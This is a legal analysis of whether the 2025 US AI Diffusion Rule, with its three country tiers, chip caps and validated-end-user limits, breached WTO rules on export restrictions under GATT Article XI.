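# WTO Compatibility of the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule and Its Country Tiers

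## The rule, its short life and the WTO law that applies

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation of January 2025 that required a government licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule sorted countries into three groups with very different access, which commentators call Tier 1 (the United States and 18 listed partners), Tier 2 (most other countries) and Tier 3 (countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau). It also controlled the closed model weights (unpublished numerical parameters) of the most advanced AI systems.

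In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Industry and several US partners had protested against it. Most Tier 2 countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose treaties limit export restrictions and unequal treatment between members. No WTO panel (the adjudicators who first rule on a dispute) has ruled on the AI Diffusion Rule, so whether it broke those treaties is still an open legal question.

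### From controls on China to a worldwide licence

The rule grew out of controls on China. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced computing chips, and the machines that make them, to Chinese buyers. It had concluded that Chinese military and intelligence services would use such chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, then designed versions for China that fell below the limits, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023 and extended them to more countries. It also began requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

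Those controls rested on the view that even a few chips were dangerous in the wrong hands. The January 2025 rule was aimed instead at large clusters of chips in countries that the earlier controls had left alone, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips working together. BIS feared diversion, the passing of controlled items from an approved buyer to a prohibited country or user. It pointed to public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries abroad, and it reasoned that a worldwide licence requirement would let it see where chips went and attach conditions to the riskier sales. BIS also wanted to preserve US leadership in AI. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the rule, treats US technological leadership as part of national security. This second aim could prove awkward in a trade dispute, because China's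 2022 WTO complaint about the earlier chip controls, which Jaffe (2026) summarises in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, quotes the same statute as evidence that the United States uses export controls to keep its technological edge.

### Twenty-two months on the books

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS published it two days later. It was an interim final rule, which binds before the agency has dealt with public comments. Companies still had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and until 15 January 2026 for some of the security measures. However, BIS wrote that it would count chip exports against the country limits from the effective date.

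On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced the rescission in a press release and said that enforcement staff had instructions not to enforce the rule. But a press release does not repeal a US regulation. A year later, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, treated the rule as legally in effect until the department completed a formal rulemaking to remove it.

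In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a rule for review that would have rescinded parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, as part of a new regulation on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. That regulation, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the bureau had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

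The repeal was partial. BIS kept one licence exception, for companies that make or develop chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. The same regulation also introduced a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which had been in Tier 2. A government considering a complaint today would therefore find parts of the old rule still in force.

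### What an export licence is

An export licence permits a transaction that the law otherwise forbids. The exporter applies to BIS, naming the item, the buyer and the use. BIS then reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. According to GAO's December 2024 report, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, BIS has 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the President. If the departments disagree, the case can go through a series of committees and then to the President.

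The licence requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends it to items made abroad with US technology or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence to be shipped to India, even if it never enters the United States.

An application's success depends largely on the review policy BIS has announced for that kind of sale. Under a *presumption of approval*, BIS expects to grant the licence unless something about the buyer or the use counts against it. Under a *presumption of denial*, it expects to refuse unless the applicant's evidence persuades it otherwise. Most US chip "bans" work this second way in practice. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the "true mechanism" of the prohibition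 in the December 2024 memory chip controls as a licence requirement joined to a presumption of denial.

The other two policies are *case-by-case review* and a *policy of denial*. In case-by-case review, BIS starts with no presumption either way. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS moved some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on condition that exporters make certain certifications. Those exports still needed a licence. A policy of denial is the harshest of the four, since BIS announces in advance that it will refuse. The AI Diffusion Rule applied it to a Tier 2 country once the country had used up its allowance of computing power.

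BIS can also write a *licence exception*, a standing permission to export without applying for a licence if the sale meets set conditions. On paper, the rule imposed the same licence requirement on every destination in the world, including Tier 1. The differences between countries lay in who could use which exception and in the presumption applied to everyone else's licence applications, so a trade lawyer looking for unequal treatment would have to read those parts as well as the main requirement.

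### The three WTO agreements

The WTO has more than 160 members. It administers trade treaties and runs a system for settling disputes about them. Three of the treaties matter here.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) applies to chips because they are goods. The AI Diffusion Rule most obviously raises questions under two GATT obligations. The first, most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, requires a member that gives any country a trade advantage to give the same advantage to every WTO member. The second generally prohibits quantitative restrictions, which limit imports or exports through bans, quotas or licence requirements rather than taxes. A defending government would rely on the GATT's exceptions, including the security exception in Article XXI, which permits certain actions that a member considers necessary to protect its essential security interests.

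The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, probably including cloud computing. It has its own MFN duty, but many of its other obligations bind a member only in sectors the member has chosen to open. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) sets minimum standards for protecting patents, copyright and trade secrets. Both treaties have security exceptions that closely follow the GATT's wording.

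It is obvious which of these treaties covers chips, but not which covers model weights, because weights are files that can cross a border without any physical object moving. BIS itself described them as "valuable intellectual property". A complainant loses little by invoking several treaties at once. China's complaint about the earlier chip controls, which dealt with services and technologies as well as goods, invoked all three agreements and a fourth, on investment measures.

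### How a panel works

Only governments can bring a WTO case, so Nvidia or a data-centre company in Malaysia would have to persuade a government to challenge the rule. The government would begin by requesting consultations, a formal invitation to negotiate. If the talks have not settled the matter after 60 days, it may ask for a panel. The respondent can delay the panel by one meeting but cannot block it, because the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, must set it up unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees not to.

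A panel normally has three members, often trade diplomats, academics or lawyers, and usually none from the countries in dispute. The panelists read written submissions from both sides, question them at hearings, and show them a draft before issuing the final report. Under the treaty on dispute settlement, panelists should objectively assess the facts and whether the measure conforms with the agreements. If they find a breach, they recommend that the member bring its measure into line, but they cannot strike down a national law or award damages for past losses. Either side may appeal to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal, but it has had no members since 2020.

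### The order of analysis, and who must prove what

Panels usually begin by establishing exactly what the government did, in which legal instrument, and how the measure operates. They then test the measure against each obligation the complainant has invoked. They need to consider the defences only if they find a breach. This order is a convention, and panels can depart from it. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia over transit routes, the panel considered the security exception first.

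The WTO rule on burden of proof comes from the Appellate Body's 1997 report in *US Wool Shirts*, which concerned India's challenge to a US limit on imports of woven wool shirts and blouses. India argued that the burden should depend on the nature of the provision invoked, regardless of which side was the complainant. The Appellate Body held that whoever asserts a claim or a defence must prove it. Once that party has produced enough evidence to raise a presumption in its favour, the other side must rebut the presumption or lose the point. The Appellate Body also treated the GATT's general exceptions as defences, which the respondent must prove.

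A government challenging the AI Diffusion Rule would first have to show, for example, that the country limits restrict exports. The rule's published text would probably provide most of the evidence, because it sets out the limits. The United States would then have to establish a defence, and an ordinary defence would fail if the evidence were evenly balanced. How much a government must prove under the security exception is more contested, because the exception's text refers to what the member itself "considers necessary".

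### Almost no precedent

Governments have used security-based export controls since the GATT began, but adjudicators have rarely ruled on them. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about US export licensing, and the GATT's member governments voted the complaint down without the kind of reasoned judgment a modern panel would write. In 2019 South Korea challenged Japan's licensing of chemicals used to make chips, then dropped the case in 2023 before any panel had ruled. China filed a complaint against the US chip controls in December 2022, and it has not reached a panel. China last amended the complaint on 10 January 2025, three days before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

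Jaffe reviewed this record and found the few decisions conflicting and poorly reasoned. He concludes that the legality of the US controls on China is a "surprisingly close call", on both the obligations and the security defence. Panels have ruled against several export restrictions that governments defended on grounds other than security, including China's quotas on rare earths in 2014. Those rulings help interpret the GATT's obligations, and a handful of recent rulings on other kinds of security measure help interpret the defence. None of these rulings covers both an export restriction and a security defence, so any verdict on the AI Diffusion Rule has to apply treaty text, and findings about other measures, to facts that no panel has examined.

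A government's legal adviser would take the questions in this order:

1. What did the rule allow and forbid for chips going to each tier?
2. Were its licences and caps export restrictions of the kind that the GATT prohibits?
3. Did the tiers break the duty to treat WTO members alike?
4. Does it change the answer that the United States placed some of its own allies in Tier 2?
5. Do the WTO treaties cover exports of closed model weights at all?
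6. Which defence should the United States choose, the security exception or the one for protecting life and health?
7. Do the risks of frontier AI count as essential security interests?
8. What could a complaint still achieve, now that BIS has rescinded the rule?

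## How the chip limits worked for each group of countries

### Counting computing power

The AI Diffusion Rule set its limits in computing power, so a buyer of faster chips could have fewer of them. The unit was total processing performance (TPP). BIS defined it with a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip multiplies. An exporter could therefore multiply the speed on the datasheet by the bit length. If a chip worked at several bit lengths, the highest result counted.

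The worldwide licence requirement applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a high TPP relative to their silicon area, and computers containing either kind.

The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022, is a useful comparison. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) lists its speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that by 8 gives 15,832 TPP, more than three times the threshold. The chip was not obsolete when the rule came out. Even in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on chips of the H100's generation.

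The rule's odd-looking limits become round numbers when converted into H100s. An allowance of 26.9 million TPP equals 1,700 chips, and a cap of 790 million TPP equals almost 50,000. BIS probably chose the chip counts first and then converted them to TPP. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, gave the same figures in "advanced GPUs".

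### Tier 1 and the headquarters test

Twelve of the 18 partners were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

BIS gave two criteria for choosing the countries on the list. First, the government had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology. Second, the country had an "ecosystem" that would enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI to further the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS did not publish an assessment of any country against these criteria or set out a procedure for other countries to apply to join the list.

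It also described the second criterion in two ways. In the part of the rule on chips, the ecosystem had to serve shared security interests. In the part on model weights, which used the same list of countries, the ecosystem had to encourage uses of AI with "significant economic benefits". A government left off the list would quote the second version because it makes the selection look partly commercial.

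A Tier 1 buyer could receive any number of chips under a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The White House's summary of this as "no restrictions" is nearly right, but the buyer did have to sign a one-time certification. In it, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to firms located or headquartered outside Tier 1 without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such firms for training the most advanced models. Once a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to send the certification to BIS.

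The exception excluded any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was outside Tier 1, even if its data centre was in a Tier 1 country. For example, a German-owned data centre in Frankfurt could use the exception, but a Swiss-owned one could not.

It is less clear how BIS would have treated the Swiss group's licence application. One provision presumed approval for all chips going to a Tier 1 country such as Germany. Another applied the country caps to buyers with a parent outside Tier 1, although Germany had no cap for the purchase to count against. The text could be read either way, and BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no practice to show which reading it would have followed. A WTO panel would have to decide how much weight to give a provision that nobody had applied.

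### Tier 2: small orders and the country cap

A Tier 2 buyer could get H100s in three main ways: as a small order, under a licence that counted against its country's cap, or as a validated end user.

The small-order exception allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS counted subsidiaries' purchases toward their ultimate parent company's allowance, so a group could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it was within its allowance, and the exporter had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. These orders did not count against the country cap, and any number of buyers in a country could place them.

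The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify for the exception, and that the exception improved on the existing system. It was an improvement for countries that already needed a licence under the October 2023 controls, but for countries like Switzerland, which had not needed one, it only softened a new restriction.

Larger orders needed a licence. BIS presumed approval until the licences for a country totalled 790 million TPP, about 49,900 H100s, over 2025 to 2027. Above that cap, it applied a policy of denial. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) calls this a presumption of denial, which is less strict than the regulation's term. The difference could matter to a WTO panel deciding whether the cap worked as a quota.

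Every Tier 2 country, from Iceland to India, had the same cap, whatever its size or the strength of its own export controls. Exporters had to attach a purchase order to each licence application, and licences normally lasted one year, which made it harder to reserve part of a cap without a real sale. Chips that broke down or left the country no longer counted towards the cap. BIS planned to publish running totals so that buyers could see how much of each cap was left.

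Because the cap was set in TPP, it allowed fewer chips as chips got faster. Khan and colleagues give a speed of 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for Nvidia's newer GB200, which works out to 40,000 TPP. A country that bought only GB200s would therefore have reached its cap with fewer than 20,000. By June 2025, the US company xAI had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 GB200s in its Colossus cluster. Under the rule's formula, those chips total about 4.4 billion TPP, more than five times the computing power that BIS would license to an entire Tier 2 country over three years.

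A Tier 2 government could qualify for a higher cap by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House said that governments signing such arrangements could "double their chip caps", but the regulation left any increase to BIS's discretion and limited it to 100 percent. The regulation's list of countries included a space for governments that had given assurances. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the codified list checked in July 2025, shows that the space was still empty.

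Two other exceptions allowed shipments that needed no licence and did not count towards the country cap. Private companies could import chips to develop, produce or store chips, but not to train AI models. Chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those for gaming computers, could also go to Tier 2 countries.

### Validated end users

A data-centre operator that wanted more chips than the cap allowed had to become a validated end user. Once BIS had approved the operator, exporters could ship to it without individual licences. This status had two versions, national and universal.

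*National* status was open to companies based anywhere except Tier 3. Each authorisation covered one country, so an operator that wanted data centres in both India and Brazil would have needed two. Each also limited the total computing power the operator could install in that country. The limit began at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, or about 40,000 H100s. It rose by the equivalent of 20,000 H100s each quarter until early 2026 and then by 50,000 a quarter, reaching 5,064 million TPP in 2027.

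BIS chose these figures to keep each operator about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size BIS thought necessary to train the most advanced models. Operators also needed BIS's permission to train a model outside Tier 1 if it exceeded the rule's threshold for controlled weights, however many chips they had.

These limits were separate from the country caps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a question-and-answer page, illustrates this with a company called ABC. Before ABC is validated, every chip it receives under a licence counts against the host country's cap. Once it becomes a national validated end user, it has its own limit and its new chips no longer count against the country's cap. Several such companies could operate in the same country, so a Tier 2 country's total supply had no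 fixed ceiling.

That makes the 790 million cap look less severe, but validated status came with demanding requirements. Operators had to meet US government security standards, have an outside assessor certify them every year, and keep windows out of the core server areas. They also had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain network equipment from companies based in Tier 3. They had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, and national operators had to include a list of their customers.

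The operator's government may also have had to cooperate. One passage of the rule made national status in Tier 2 conditional on an arrangement between that government and the United States. Another provided only that the United States might seek assurances before approving an operator. If the first passage applied, a company that met every security standard could still be denied national status because its government had no such arrangement.

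*Universal* status was for companies based in Tier 1, such as the large American cloud providers. A single authorisation covered data centres everywhere outside Tier 3. As the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations points out, it came with no limit on the number of chips. The limits were shares of the company's own computing power:

- No more than 25 percent could be outside Tier 1.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any single country outside Tier 1.
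- A company based in the United States could have no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

The limits grew with a company's total computing power, so they don't convert to a fixed number of H100s. An American operator with the equivalent of one million H100s could have put up to 250,000 of them outside Tier 1, with at most 70,000 in any one country there, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. None of these chips would have counted against a country cap.

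Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argues that these percentages would have left most of Tier 2 short of chips, because a company could use up 21 of its 25 percent in three countries and would naturally pick large markets such as India and Brazil. The arithmetic is right, and the incentive seems plausible. But Brookings treats the percentages as limits on sales, when they actually limited where operators could locate the computing power they owned. A customer in a smaller country could still rent capacity in a data centre elsewhere, at least for running models, which the rule did not restrict.

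The table converts the fixed limits into H100s at 15,832 TPP each.

| Limit | Applies to | Million TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Each buyer, per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | Each Tier 2 country | 790 | 49,900 |
| Country cap with the maximum increase | Each Tier 2 country giving assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | Each company in each country | 633 | 40,000 |
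| National validated end user, late 2025 | Each company in each country | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, late 2026 | Each company in each country | 4,272.75 | 269,900 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | Each company in each country | 5,064 | 319,900 |

### Tier 3

For Tier 3, BIS kept its existing chip controls. It applied a presumption of denial to any application to send advanced data-centre chips to these countries, and to any application from a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was there, wherever the chips were going. BIS therefore treated a Chinese-owned data centre in Germany like one in China. The small-order exception did not apply, and data centres in Tier 3 could not obtain validated status.

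Exporters could still send some less powerful chips, and some chips not meant for data centres, after giving BIS 25 days' notice, but the H100 did not qualify.

According to Gibson Dunn, the Tier 3 members in Asia and the Middle East were China (including Hong Kong), Macau, Afghanistan, Burma, Cambodia, North Korea, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Syria. The African members were the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, South Sudan and Zimbabwe. The remaining members were Russia, Belarus, Cyprus, Cuba, Haiti and Venezuela. Gibson Dunn's list omits Nicaragua, which BIS had moved into the arms-embargoed group in March 2024. The inclusion of Cyprus is surprising because it belongs to the European Union, whose other members were split between Tiers 1 and 2.

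### Which of these countries belong to the WTO

Only WTO members can bring a complaint or claim the benefit of the treaties. The United States and all 18 of its Tier 1 partners are members. Taiwan joined as a separate customs territory, which does not require recognition as a state.

Tier 3 includes both WTO members and non-members. China, Hong Kong and Macau are separate members. Afghanistan, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Cuba, Cyprus, Haiti, Nicaragua, Russia, Venezuela and Zimbabwe are also members. The other eleven countries in the tier, including Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Syria, were not members when the rule came out.

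Of the WTO's 166 members in January 2025, 131 were in Tier 2, 19 in Tier 1 and 15 in Tier 3. The remaining member was the European Union, which belongs alongside its own member states. Brookings puts Tier 2 at about 150 countries, so most of them could have brought a WTO complaint. Algeria, Ethiopia, Serbia and Uzbekistan were among those that could not, because they were not members. Tier 2 members also had the most reason to complain, because the rule imposed new limits on them and left the chip controls on Tier 3 largely unchanged.

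### Three orders for the same chip

Suppose a German, a Swiss and a Chinese company each order 20,000 H100s for a data centre in their home country. None has a foreign parent or validated status. Each order comes to about 317 million TPP.

The German company signs its certification. Its order is above 253 million TPP, so the exporter sends the certification to BIS before the first shipment. The exporter needs no licence, and the company can order another 20,000 chips the following month on the same terms.

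The Swiss company's order is far above the small-order allowance, so the exporter applies for a licence. BIS presumes approval, and the order uses up 40 percent of Switzerland's cap. A second order of the same size, from this company or any other Swiss buyer without validated status, brings the total to 80 percent. That leaves about 157 million TPP, enough for 9,900 H100s, so a third order for 20,000 would exceed the cap.

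The rule did not explain what BIS would do with an order that was partly over the cap. The third buyer could perhaps have cut its order to 9,900 chips, but it could not have bought all 20,000 under the ordinary cap, even if it had a clean record and BIS saw no risk of diversion. If Switzerland had given assurances and received the maximum increase, the cap would have covered four full orders and fallen about 200 chips short of a fifth. A buyer with national validated status could have bought its 20,000 chips without using any of the cap.

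A Chinese company's licence application faces a presumption of denial, even for a single chip. The company cannot use the small-order exception, and the presumption still applies if it builds its data centre in Germany or Switzerland.

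## Whether the licences and caps were prohibited export restrictions

Article XI:1 of the GATT forbids a WTO member to limit exports to other members through quotas, licences or any other measure except a tax or charge. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for every destination and capped the computing power that BIS would license to each Tier 2 country. Defences aside, the cap almost certainly broke Article XI:1, and the licence requirement probably did too. The case against the certifications that Tier 1 buyers had to sign is weaker. It is also unclear whether Article XI:1 covers chips shipped between two foreign countries.

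### What the article covers

Article XI:1 applies to the "exportation or sale for export" of products destined for another member's territory. A US licence requirement for Iran or North Korea raises no issue under the article, because neither country belongs to the WTO. The rule also required licences for transfers within a foreign country, such as a move from one Malaysian company's data centre to another's. On an ordinary reading, the article does not cover these transfers either, since the chips never leave the country.

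Article XI's own exceptions are narrow. They allow temporary export restrictions to relieve critical shortages of food or other essential products, restrictions needed to apply grading or marketing standards, and some limits on farm and fish imports. BIS justified the rule by citing diversion and US leadership, not a shortage of chips, so the United States would need a defence from elsewhere in the GATT. Article XI also leaves governments free to tax exports, but the US Constitution forbids export taxes.

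### When a licence counts as a restriction

GATT adjudicators have accepted some licences and rejected others, depending mainly on whether officials could refuse them. According to the WTO's *Article XI General Elimination of Quantitative Restrictions*, an official digest of GATT decisions, the distinction goes back at least to 1950, when a working party of GATT members objected that officials of Haiti's tobacco monopoly issued import licences at their discretion. Five years later Haiti explained that its law required them to issue licences for as much tobacco as the market demanded, and a second working party found no breach. In 1978 a panel also accepted European import licences for processed fruit and vegetables, which the authorities issued on the fifth working day after an application.

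*Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988) applied the distinction between automatic and non-automatic licences to exports. To ease American complaints about dumping, Japan's trade ministry had pressed its chip makers not to export below cost. It did this without a binding order, by making repeated requests, requiring companies to report their export prices, and monitoring their costs. The European Economic Community complained, and the panel found that this pressure worked like a binding rule. The panel also found that Japan had taken up to three months to issue export licences for chips going to countries other than the United States, and held that these licences were "non-automatic" and therefore restricted exports.

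*India – Quantitative Restrictions* (1999) turned this into a general rule. The United States had challenged India's import licensing, and the panel held that discretionary licences limit trade "by their very nature", because officials may refuse some applications. The case was about imports, but Article XI:1 uses the same words for imports and exports, and the panel relied on the Japanese export case.

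*China – Raw Materials* (2012) offers only limited support for a challenge to the rule. The panel reasoned that a licence requirement could be lawful if it merely implemented a restriction that another GATT provision allowed and added no limit of its own. China's requirement failed because officials could demand unspecified extra documents. Jaffe suggests that a panel reviewing the US rule might find no breach of Article XI if the licensing criteria were clear enough and the panel expected the security defence to succeed.

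However, the Appellate Body declared those licensing findings "moot and of no legal effect", according to the WTO's *Findings and Conclusions in the Appellate Body Report WT/DS394/AB/R* (2014). It did so on procedural grounds because, according to a note on the legal website Mondaq, the complainants had not properly linked the measures to the obligations they were supposed to breach. The Appellate Body never decided whether the panel had read Article XI correctly, so a later panel could adopt the reasoning but would not be following a valid ruling.

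China's argument in that appeal also went unanswered, and the United States might want to use it. According to the Appellate Body's report, China argued that discretion in licensing does not by itself restrict exports. A complainant would have to show that the licensing system limits the quantity of exports, and the possibility that an official might misuse a power would not be enough. China added that licensing cannot be unlawful in itself, because a separate WTO agreement regulates import licensing without banning it. The United States opposed China in that case and asked the Appellate Body to uphold the panel's findings.

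### Applying the case law to the rule

BIS wrote that it would judge licence applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. That is a discretionary system under the *India* ruling. A presumption of approval made refusal unlikely for many Tier 2 buyers but did not oblige BIS to grant a licence. BIS's 90-day deadline is also about as long as the delays that counted against Japan.

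China's argument would be a weak answer to this, because China had evidence that its officials always granted a licence when the exporter submitted the listed documents, whereas BIS announced in advance which applications it expected to refuse.

The Tier 2 cap is an even easier case. Article XI:1 explicitly mentions quotas, and a limit of about 49,900 H100s over three years is effectively a quota. BIS's choice to count computing power instead of chips makes no difference, because the limit still determined how many chips of any given model a country could buy. The cap would count as a restriction even on China's narrow reading, which requires a limit on quantity.

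The cap was still a limit despite its exceptions, which the United States could cite in its defence. Small orders did not count towards the cap, approved data-centre operators had their own allowances, and a government could negotiate an increase, but these routes had limits or conditions of their own. In the 1978 fruit and vegetable case, the panel accepted the automatic licences but held that a minimum import price was a restriction, even though any seller could comply by charging more.

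BIS's power to approve sales above the cap would do little to weaken the case that the cap was an export restriction. In *Semi-Conductors*, informal pressure was enough to count as a restriction. BIS's published policy of denial was considerably firmer, and even the milder "presumption of denial" that Gibson Dunn describes would probably count as one too.

The separate limits on approved operators restricted exports too. An American cloud company could put no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one country outside Tier 1. A company that ships chips to its own data centre abroad is still exporting them, so the limit applied to exports even without a sale.

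The presumption of denial for Tier 3 came close to an outright prohibition, which Article XI:1 also expressly bans. Most of the presumption dated from the 2022 and 2023 controls, which China has already challenged, so a complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule would add little. The presumption also restricted exports to a Tier 1 country, because chips for a Chinese-owned data centre in Germany would be destined for Germany.

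Eligible Tier 1 buyers only had to sign the certification. In *Raw Materials*, China and the panel agreed that requiring a document restricts exports only if the document, by its nature, has a limiting effect. A standard form that every eligible buyer can sign looks more like the automatic licences of 1978.

A claim about the certification alone would probably fail. A complainant's strongest example from the form would be the buyer's promise not to pass chips to companies outside Tier 1 without BIS's permission, but that promise limited what the buyer did with the chips after receiving them and would have stopped few sales to the buyer itself. A claim about sales to a Swiss-owned company in Germany is stronger, because that company needed an ordinary discretionary licence.

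### The argument that only quota licences count

Jaffe's broader defence of US licensing starts from the purpose of Article XI, which was to replace quotas with tariffs because tariffs are easier to see and to negotiate down. On this view, Article XI bans only the "export licences" that governments use to share out a quota, so it doesn't cover a licence that screens buyers for security reasons.

Governments' past behaviour offers some support for this. In the rare earths case, the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export quotas under Article XI. China also restricted which companies could export, for example by requiring a minimum amount of capital. The complainants challenged those requirements only under the special commitments China had made on joining the WTO. Jaffe takes this as a sign that they did not think Article XI covered licensing conditions unrelated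 to a quota, though they may simply have chosen the claim that was easier to win.

Jaffe also suggests that *Semi-Conductors* helps the United States, because the European side successfully argued that Japan's licences worked like quota licences. But the finding that the *India* panel quoted from that case was based on delay and on the licences not being automatic, and does not mention a quota.

The article's wording also counts against the argument. It lists quotas and licences separately and then adds "other measures", which would be odd if licences mattered only as part of a quota. The exceptions in Article XI cover shortages and grading standards but not security, and a drafter who thought security licences were outside the article might have been expected to say so. South Korea claimed in its 2019 complaint against Japan, which it later dropped, that security licensing broke Article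 XI:1 although no quota was involved.

Governments have tolerated one another's security controls for decades, and the United States could argue that this shows how they interpret Article XI. A 1983 panel rejected a similar argument about French import quotas, some of which had been in force since 1944. Hong Kong had never brought a case against the quotas, but the panel refused to treat its silence as acceptance.

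Even if the argument holds for the controls on China, it fails for the Tier 2 cap, because licences that counted against a fixed national total were quota licences even under the American definition. The United States could say that the quota served security and not commerce, but that would be relevant to its defences. Panels have generally not considered a government's reasons when deciding whether a restriction exists. When the European Community defended the French quotas on social and economic grounds, the panel said that such matters lay outside Article XI.

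The argument could still help with licences that did not draw on a cap, such as those for China.

### A cap that no country had reached

BIS never enforced the rule, so it never refused a licence for exceeding a country's cap. Many Tier 2 countries would have taken years to reach the cap, and some would never have reached it. The United States might therefore argue that the cap did not restrict exports.

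GATT panels have rejected the argument that a quota must actually reduce trade to count as a restriction. A 1990 panel noted that an import quota is a restriction "whether or not it actually impeded imports", because the GATT protects the conditions of competition and not just the volume of trade. In a 1984 case brought by the United States, Japan argued that its leather quotas had not necessarily hindered American exports. The panel presumed harm anyway, partly because quotas raise transaction costs and create uncertainty that can affect investment plans.

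That reasoning applies well to data centres, which companies plan years ahead. In January 2025, a Swiss company designing a site for 60,000 H100s knew that the ordinary cap was too small for the site before anyone in Switzerland had bought a chip under the rule.

A harder objection for a complainant is that BIS never applied the rule. The *India* panel remarked that a panel can review an unapplied measure only if it is mandatory, meaning certain to be applied. The United States would say that BIS had discretion over every licence application, so the rule was not certain to be applied. But from 15 May 2025 the regulation required exporters to have a licence or qualify for an exception, and under the *India* ruling a discretionary licence requirement is itself the restriction. Jaffe similarly argues of the China controls that a member can challenge a rule as written, without waiting for a refused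 sale.

The certainty ended when the Commerce Department announced the rule's rescission on 13 May 2025. A complaint filed before then would have been stronger.

### The duty to notify

In 2012 the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods, on which all members sit, decided that members must notify all their quantitative restrictions and give a WTO justification for each. The decision covers restrictions on exports as well as imports, including prohibitions and non-automatic licensing. Members must report changes within six months, so a notification of the AI Diffusion Rule would have been due by mid-July 2025.

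Jaffe knows of no US notification to the WTO of the chip controls on China, and he did not examine the AI Diffusion Rule. It is unconfirmed whether the United States notified the rule. A complainant should search the WTO's public database of quantitative restrictions before alleging a failure to notify.

A missing notification would not prove a breach of Article XI. A notification that cited the security exception might be more damaging, since the United States would come close to admitting that the rule was a restriction that needed an exception. The decision also weakens the argument that Article XI never covered security licences. WTO guidance on the decision gives weapons and nuclear material as examples of goods that members restrict, and lists the security exception among the provisions that may justify a restriction. Controls that Article XI did not cover would need no justification.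 The guidance does not bind a panel, but it is recent and comes from the WTO.

### From Taiwan to Poland

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's data-centre chips. A Taiwanese company shipping a large order of H100 servers directly to an ordinary buyer in Poland, which was in Tier 2, would need a US licence under the foreign direct product rule, even if Taiwan's government had no objection to the sale. The legal question is whether the United States would then be restricting an "exportation" within the meaning of Article XI:1.

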